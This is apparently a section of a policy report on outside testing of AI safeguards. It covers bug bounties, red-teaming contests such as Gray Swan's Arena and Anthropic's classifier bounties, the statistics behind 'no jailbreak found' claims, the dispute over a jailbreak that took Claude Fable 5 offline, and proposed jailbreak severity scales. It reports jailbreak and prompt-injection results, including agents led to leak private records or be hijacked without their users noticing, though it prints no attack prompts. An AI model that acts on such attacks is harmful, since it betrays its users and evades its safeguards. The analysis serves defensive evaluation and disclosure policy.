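Regulators in other fields have left companies less choice about disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to run disclosure programmes, according to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). HackerOne notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to have and enforce a disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027. Both sets of rules concern cybersecurity, so a company could comply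 and still refuse reports about harmful answers from its AI model.

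## Do outside testers find what staff and auditors miss?

Independent channels, standard forms and legal protection are worthwhile only if outsiders find flaws that a company's own testers and auditors would have missed. The evidence for this is good for ordinary software but patchier for AI. Results are harder to interpret when outsiders find nothing, and AI companies now cite such results when they release models.

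### Two web browsers

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) looked at three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 rewards, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the flaws that Google patched and announced in that time, and 24% of Mozilla's.

The other three-quarters of the known flaws came from staff and from people outside the bounties. Nobody can tell how many of the bounty hunters' flaws the staff would have found a few months later, and neither share includes flaws that everyone missed. Still, a quarter is a large share for the money. According to Network Computing, the rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day. The full cost of the bounties was higher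 because these averages leave out the time staff spent checking reports.

Most people who earned a reward earned only one, so at least some of the flaws were found by many people who each noticed a single problem. A small hired team would find that hard to match. But bounty hunters could read much of the code of both browsers, while people who attack a commercial AI model through a chat window have nothing comparable to read.

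### An examined voting system

Swiss Post, the national postal service, put a new online voting system through several kinds of testing in 2019. Federal law required certification and publication of the source code before first use, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*. An accredited body attacked the system as part of certification. The federal government and the cantons also wanted an attack that anyone could join, so that many more people would test the system.

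IPC's *Swiss Post temporarily suspends its e-voting system* (2019) reports that about 3,200 people took part in a test of the system between 25 February and 24 March. They submitted 173 findings, of which Swiss Post and the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest severity category. Nobody broke into the system or altered a vote.

Meanwhile, on 12 March, researchers reading the source code reported a significant flaw in universal verifiability, which should let observers check that the count is correct, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019). Researchers also found a flaw in individual verifiability, which lets voters check that the system has recorded their own votes properly. This second flaw affected the older system that four cantons were already using, and those cantons could not use the system in the vote on 19 May.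 According to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, the Chancellery commissioned outside experts to examine the older system and decided to reassess its own certification and authorisation procedures. It had no sign that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier votes.

Outsiders had found serious flaws in a system that officials had already let people use to vote. The contest's results alone would have suggested that the new system was in good order. The contestants were trying to break in, and the flaw of 12 March would not have helped them. The researchers needed the code because they were checking whether the mathematics did what Swiss Post said it did. The two groups were not clearly separate, since the Chancellery described the people who found the March flaw as testers working in the course of the contest. In *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting*,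 it credited the contest and the publication of the code together.

Switzerland has kept both. Swiss Post now runs a bug bounty for the voting system and has repeated the public test in each of the past three years. Its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) cites a 2022 federal ordinance on electronic voting. In the 2024 test, outsiders submitted four findings, and Swiss Post confirmed one, of low severity. In 2025 it paid one reward of €500, according to its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*.

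In the 2026 test, Swiss Post received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs (Swiss Post, 2026). One of the six was high severity and one was medium, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). Compared with 2025, traffic came from about twice as many internet addresses, and Swiss Post let 20 selected testers examine the system in more detail. Either change could explain the better results, though the events of 2019 make the extra access a plausible reason.

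### Public contests for AI

OpenAI received about 1,500 entries to its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest and awarded 20 prizes, but one researcher thought the entries revealed no new failure modes.

Later contests gave people something specific to break. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, an online platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest held there in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, some of them unreleased. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, where they might, for example, have access to private medical records they were not supposed to reveal. Software judged the entries first. AISI, which helped pay for the contest, reviewed appeals, according to Gray Swan.

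More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. Entrants repeatedly got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. Prompt injections succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for requests typed directly into the chat. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts per rule.

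These 62,000 successes represent far fewer flaws, because many entrants reused the same templates with small changes. The organisers also did not record which weaknesses each developer's staff already knew about, so nobody can count the new discoveries. The contest does show that motivated strangers could break, within a month, agents that companies had released or were about to release. Even if staff knew of all these weaknesses, they had not managed to fix them.

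Gray Swan followed this with a contest on prompt injection alone, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from AISI and CAISI. The developers could therefore study attacks on competitors' models as well as on their own, which a private bounty does not allow.

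Developers' own testing has improved too. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and uses it only internally. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the prompt-injection contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on one older model and one kind of attack. Even so, the result weakens the argument that companies need a crowd because their staff can't make enough attempts. A crowd may still think of kinds of attack that an automated tester never tries.

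Some of those ideas end up in automated testers anyway. Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to train an AI agent that searches for weaknesses, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. A contest can therefore help find weaknesses after it closes, but nobody will credit the contestants for them.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 for prompt injections. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), contestants attacked agents in the form companies deploy, so the results should be easier to apply to real products than those of the 2025 contest.

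Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that clever contestants in 2024 could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, and that the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep it engaged. If few attacks succeed in a future contest, the models may have improved, the best attackers may have left, or both.

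### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of outsiders failing to break a safeguard, and of what happened afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype of the company's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted 183 participants as active, each of whom sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the filters at least three times. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

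Hunters could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a technique that got answers to all ten. Anthropic also paid for partial successes, and it paid hunters a total of $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about the hours they spent.

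The prototype was an unusually hard target, and it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it as it was. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but staff traced the result to a programming error that let a little text through after a filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a defeat of the filters, which is fair if the question is how well the filters classify text. But a real attacker could have exploited the error, which staff had missed until outsiders found it.

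Anthropic then ran an open challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One used a technique that Anthropic judged to be universal, and another used one that it considered borderline.

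The demonstration was easier for attackers in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer counted, whereas hunters in the invited test usually got feedback once and could then try again. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged all week, while in normal service it could have noticed the attackers and blocked their techniques. The questions and participants also differed, and the filters probably did too. Still, if Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have announced another test with no universal jailbreak, after roughly 2,600 hours of effort.

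Anthropic has since used more bounties to compare four filter designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Here, a universal jailbreak is one that reached that level of detail on all eight. The hours are the bounty hunters' own estimates of how long a jailbreak took to find.

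| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
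| The version for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Hunters made 569,000 attempts on the third design and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had not attracted the right people, or had not given them enough time and equipment.

The commercial version has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, at one in 198,000 attempts, but this is weak evidence that it is the most robust. If it were as weak as the oldest design, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement is probably real, because the researchers also tested the newer filters on stored attacks, but the bounty alone does not establish it.

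### The 1,000 hours before Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that testers in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, as ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported. The bounty tested safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Fable 5, describes two bounties in more detail. A public bounty run by Gray Swan and Anthropic had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believed took roughly 1,000 hours. Testers attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak, but twice got the model to complete a single task, one of the simpler ones. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000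 submissions, none of them successful. It was so hard that Anthropic and Gray Swan began paying its testers by the hour to keep them interested.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. Hunters could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. The private bounty was short, and checks on participants limited how many people took part. The safeguards also differed between the two models, because one component has to be trained separately for each.

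AISI's professional testers got further than the crowd. They attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards with manual and automated methods, and within a few hours they got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes lead the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not yet reliably get it to finish long ones. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting.

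A private firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with the new safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the technique against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. Two other firms completed none of the tasks they tried. None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak when the model launched, so Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it left out most of what outsiders had learned.

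### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak can show

Suppose that each hour of testing has the same chance, p, of producing a universal jailbreak, and that the hours are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n hours without one is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long silence would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make the silence less than 5% likely, so the highest value that survives is the solution of

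(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

After 1,000 hours without a success, the upper bound is 0.003 per hour. At that rate, testers would expect about three successes in the next 1,000 hours of similar testing, and 300 in 100,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But if it were 0.001, meaning a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour bounty would find nothing 37% of the time.

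In Anthropic's 2025 tests, invited testers found no universal jailbreaks in an estimated 4,720 hours, which puts the upper bound on the discovery rate at about 0.0006 per hour. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration would produce about 2.4 universal jailbreaks, and participants found one. The public success would therefore not have been surprising even if the two tests had been identical.

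Lowering the bound takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that attackers would succeed less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 hours of testing without a successful attack. That is about 150 people working full-time for a year, and the calculation starts again whenever somebody finds a jailbreak.

### Why the bound is still too optimistic

Testers differ in skill. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against the third filter design without producing a universal jailbreak, but a few experts with better tools produced several. A bound calculated from one group's results doesn't apply to a more skilled group that didn't take part. This matters most for threats such as state-backed attackers, who have time and money and won't join a bounty.

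One person's hours are not independent either. Someone who has spent 29 hours learning how a filter behaves is much better placed than someone in their first hour, and the public demonstration held for five days before four participants got through in the next two. If 20 people each work for 50 hours and all of them fail, the result is closer to 20 independent failures than to 1,000, so it is safer to count people than hours. The 183 active hunters in the invited test give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar hunters who would succeed, which means a group of 1,000 could contain 16 who would. Readers cannot make the same calculation for the public part of the Fable 5 bounty, because Anthropic's account gives attempts and hours but not the number of people.

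**Rewards limit how long people search.** Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company, told Forbes about competing in more than 1,000 Arena challenges over almost a year and earning $10,000, which is less than $10 a challenge. Bettridge did it at first for fun, but people who need the money have to be choosier. Someone who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere should give up on a $35,000 prize once the chance of winning it seems to fall below about 0.3% per hour. The prize therefore gives hunters little reason to look for flaws that are harder to find than that, while a criminal or a government may value a working jailbreak at much more than $35,000.

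Hunters may also choose not to report what they find, because a technique might be worth more to them later or because the secrecy rules deter them. The organiser will then record a failure, but the calculation assumes that every success is reported.

**Success has a narrow definition.** The Fable 5 announcement concerned universal jailbreaks, so the two successes on single tasks did not count against it, and AISI's partial success would not have either. The distinction is reasonable, because a jailbreak that works on everything is more dangerous than one that works on a single task. But an attacker with one goal needs a jailbreak for only one task. A lack of reported jailbreaks also doesn't show how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Similarly, the Swiss contestants could have tried to break into the voting system for years without noticing that its checks on the count were faulty.

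**The system changes.** In the bounty before Fable 5's launch, testers spent the 1,000 hours on a different model from the one Anthropic was releasing. Developers also adjust filters after launch, sometimes loosening them because customers complain about refusals. Attackers improve too, and Trajectory Labs needed only five days to adapt a technique from one version to the next. Some changes make a system safer, so an old result may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Hours of testing without a finding on one version therefore can't simply be added to hours on the next.

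### What a programme has to publish

A company that wants others to treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence of safety has to show how hard people tried to find them. Readers need to know the total hours spent, how many people took part, how the hours were spread among them, and whether any of them had broken similar systems before. Sharma and colleagues provided some of this context by defining an active participant, checking their estimates of hours against surveys and giving a confidence interval. Without a rule for who counts as a participant, a company can add idle accounts to its total. Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose queries the filters rarely refused, since those people may have joined for free access to the model.

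Readers need to know a bounty programme's rules as well as how much effort went into the testing. A programme should state exactly which model and safeguards people attacked, whether customers use the same ones, which tools hunters could use, what counted as success and how much it paid. It should also report near misses, which Sharma and colleagues did well. Nine of their 113 reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, which is much more informative than saying only that none got all ten. Programmes should also publish at least the number of rejected reports and the reasons for rejecting them, because otherwise a company could hide unfavourable results by rejecting the reports that contain them.

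None of this shows that the testers were capable of finding a flaw if one existed. An organiser can test this by giving them a system with a known weakness. Another option is to run the same attacks on several models, as FAR.AI did. It combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that these attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

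The two zeros are informative because the same search found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI reports that it cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and about $278 for Gemini, while it spent more than $14,200 on each of the other two models without a success. The 3/n rule fits these random attacks better than it fits human hunters, because a computer drew every attack in the same way, whereas people's effort and skill change over time. With no success in 1,000 draws, at most about 0.3% of such attacks would work on Fable 5. This bound covers only combinations of techniques that were already public, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. The main reason to keep paying people to look is that someone may invent a new technique, which the bound does not cover.

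## Who judges how serious a reported flaw is

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous a jailbreak was, and the government's decision took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. No independent body was responsible for settling the disagreement.

### How one report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after bounty hunters, government testers and its own staff had attacked its safeguards. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Because Mythos 5 is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give the public something close to Mythos 5.

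Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and said that other companies' leading models were also a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

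An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

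The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company later tested this and found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic's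 first statement did not mention. Every model in the comparison could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He also rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the shutdown.

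Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic kept it online until the order arrived. They disagree about how much warning the company had and whether it needed to act. Anthropic announced its new filter 18 days after the order, so it probably could not have fixed the jailbreak in 90 minutes, but it could have paused access.

Anthropic has published the better evidence about the jailbreak itself. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris also wrote that the researchers had used a manual process to turn Fable 5's answers into scripts. However, Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the report. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find these particular vulnerabilities, but it doesn't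 show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the technique on more difficult code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government may have had reasons it did not publish. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the site could not establish the basis for the suspicion (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. The government and Anthropic were also on bad terms before June. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls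 before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was based on Amazon's report.

Separately, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, publicly claimed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed on cybersecurity and chemistry. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the posts did not prove a real jailbreak, and the public evidence remains disputed. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Anthropic does not treat such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes such prompts itself.

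### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which left developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to step in. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The model for it is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

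Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
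| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The first criterion concerns skill in hacking and the third concerns skill in using AI models, so a jailbreak could produce work that impresses professional hackers but still require an expert in prompting. If the model gives many wrong answers along with right ones, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.

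The scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak or if combining it with another known weakness makes both more dangerous. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

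If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. On Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale that gives the lowest grade to the finding that had just led to it losing access to its best product for weeks. This is a good reason for outsiders to examine the scale closely, though Amazon is also helping to draft it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the jailbreak as minor at most, but says Anthropic is trying to write rules that the whole industry may have to follow.

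### How the baseline changes a grade

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, but graders could still raise the level because Anthropic lists a novel, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to do so. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the grade is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker has gained nothing.

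This is a sensible way to measure how much a jailbreak adds to the danger. Blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them, and it hinders the many people who look for vulnerabilities to fix them. But such a grade needs a date and a list of the tools graders used for comparison. It is also a poor measure of how dangerous the underlying flaw is. For example, attackers exploited Log4Shell on a large scale after it became public, while many organisations were still repairing their systems.

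A moving baseline also makes a company's grades depend on its competitors' safeguards. If graders include in the baseline whatever attackers can get from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI broke cheaply, a similar jailbreak of a better-protected model may look unimportant. The weakest safeguards in the industry would then set the standard for everyone. Developers also raise the baseline themselves whenever they release a model. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named in its test of the exploit code were its own.

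Other scales can rank the same jailbreaks in a different order. Mozilla's AI bounty programme, 0DIN, scores them out of 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, and the rest on how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model from every vendor therefore scores at least 4, whatever it produces. On Anthropic's scale it could still be CJS-0, if attackers can already do the same things with ordinary tools. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding whether a jailbreak is an emergency.

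Neither score depends much on where people use the model. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft's view is that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to data or triggered automated actions. That works well after an attack, but a developer triaging a new report usually has to judge severity before anyone knows the consequences.

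### Who has adopted the scale

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have adopted the CJS scale, and no other company appeared to be using it under that name. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has published a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Version 1.0, released by early November, uses almost the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and the same moving baseline.

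The forum treats capability gain as the most important criterion, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A score of 3 means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as a model with no safeguards. A score of 0 means it offers no improvement on existing tools. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still do harm and that companies should handle it under their usual policies. That guidance would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about whether a jailbreak with little apparent capability gain required urgent action.

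The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework before then. Even a final version would not settle who does the grading. Two people using the same scale can disagree about whether a weaker model "can do the same", especially if one spends an hour trying and the other a week.

Companies also disagree about more basic terms. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. In its 2026 tests of filter designs, Anthropic required detailed answers to all eight questions. A jailbreak that got detailed answers to seven would be universal by FAR.AI's measure but not by Anthropic's. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses "universal" for added text that gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A company can therefore truthfully announce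 that nobody found a universal jailbreak even though another tester would have reported one.

### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks. The programme requires no NDA and lets researchers warn other companies and publish on an agreed date. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

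The cyber programme makes Anthropic's judgements easier to challenge. The company plans to use the draft scale to decide how to respond, so a researcher can work out a score independently and, after disclosure, explain publicly why Anthropic's is too low. Anthropic's biology bounty allows neither, because its rubric is hidden and researchers are bound by an NDA. The cyber programme offers no reward, so Anthropic saves no money by giving a report a low grade, though protecting its reputation could still be a reason to do so. Without a reward, skilled people who need to be paid may also prefer to work on something else.

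Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks. They also want Anthropic to extend the cyber programme's terms to chemical and biological jailbreaks.

### Developers, governments, auditors and panels as graders

| | Developer | Government | Auditor | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader can see | Its own logs, safeguards and models | What companies share, plus secret intelligence | Non-public records, under contract | The report and whatever the company provides |
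| Reason to doubt the grade | A high grade is embarrassing and may be expensive | Politics may influence it, and officials fear blame for an attack | The auditor may want to be hired again | Whoever picks the members can influence the result |
| Speed | Hours or days | Hours, in the Fable 5 case | Weeks, unless already working inside the company | Days, if appointed in advance |
| Power | Can repair or withdraw the model | Can force a withdrawal | Can publish or withhold a favourable opinion | Can advise or publish |

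Developers will probably always grade reports first, because they have the logs and can start on a repair immediately. The problem is that they usually make the final decision too. Under the appeals process that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, a company could still overrule the independent expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and the company would include it in published statistics. The public could then see if a developer habitually graded flaws too low.

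Governments are the only graders in the table that can make an unwilling company withdraw a model. They may also know when criminals or foreign agents are already using a jailbreak. But in June the government acted one day after Jassy's call to Bessent and did not publish its evidence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Officials reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

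Acting on a single report also gives great influence to whoever makes it. Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury secretary, and the next day the government shut down access to a model over a finding that weaker models could reproduce. xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report about a chemical weapon. A common scale would help correct this if someone applied it to every report, regardless of who sent it. Without one, companies may become more cautious about what they tell officials. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned of this after the Fable 5 order.

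Auditors are too slow to grade an urgent report unless they already work inside the company. They are better able to check how a company has graded many reports over time. An auditor could repeat the tests for a sample of reports to see whether the grades were consistent, or search the logs for signs that anyone had used a jailbreak the company dismissed as minor. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An auditor who arrives after that would have to rely on the data the company had chosen to keep.

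A panel of cybersecurity experts would have been the best judge of the main technical question in June, which was whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. The panel could have tried the same tasks on other models, then used the technique on harder code to see whether Fable 5 did better. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would employ outside specialists for this work. A panel would be less useful if the government's real concern was secret intelligence about China, unless some members had security clearance. The panel would also need a right to see the evidence. In June, Amazon decided to share its report with the government, and Anthropic decided to share it with Moussouris.

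## The costs and dangers of paying outsiders to test

Someone has to read each report and try to reproduce what it describes before anyone can grade it. AI tools have made reports much quicker to write, and in 2026 several well-known bug bounties stopped paying because they could not keep up with the reports or the repairs. Testing can also do harm, as AISI found in July.

### What a programme costs

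In the 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Levermore estimated that a trial bounty would cost between $50,000 and $500,000, plus one to six months of staff time. The judged contest would be the cheapest design, with about $50,000 in prizes and six weeks of work. The trusted-tester design would cost $260,000, including $60,000 to bring about 20 people together for a week, and would take at least four months of work, mostly for recruitment and background checks. The threshold bounty would also take four months and require about $500,000 in prizes.

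Levermore calculated that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. The estimate comes from dividing HackerOne's yearly payouts, $57 million in 2021, by its one million registered accounts. But fewer than 1% of accounts had ever earned a prize, so the same payouts come to more than $5,700 for each successful hunter. OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest looks cheaper, at about $7 in credits per entry, but its staff also spent roughly two days on the prize criteria and a few more on judging. One researcher recommended spending longer on the criteria next time.

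Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Levermore listed it among the most significant downsides of a trial bounty, because the people able to run one could be auditing or red teaming instead. Only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of leading AI systems, so a month spent writing prize criteria could delay an audit.

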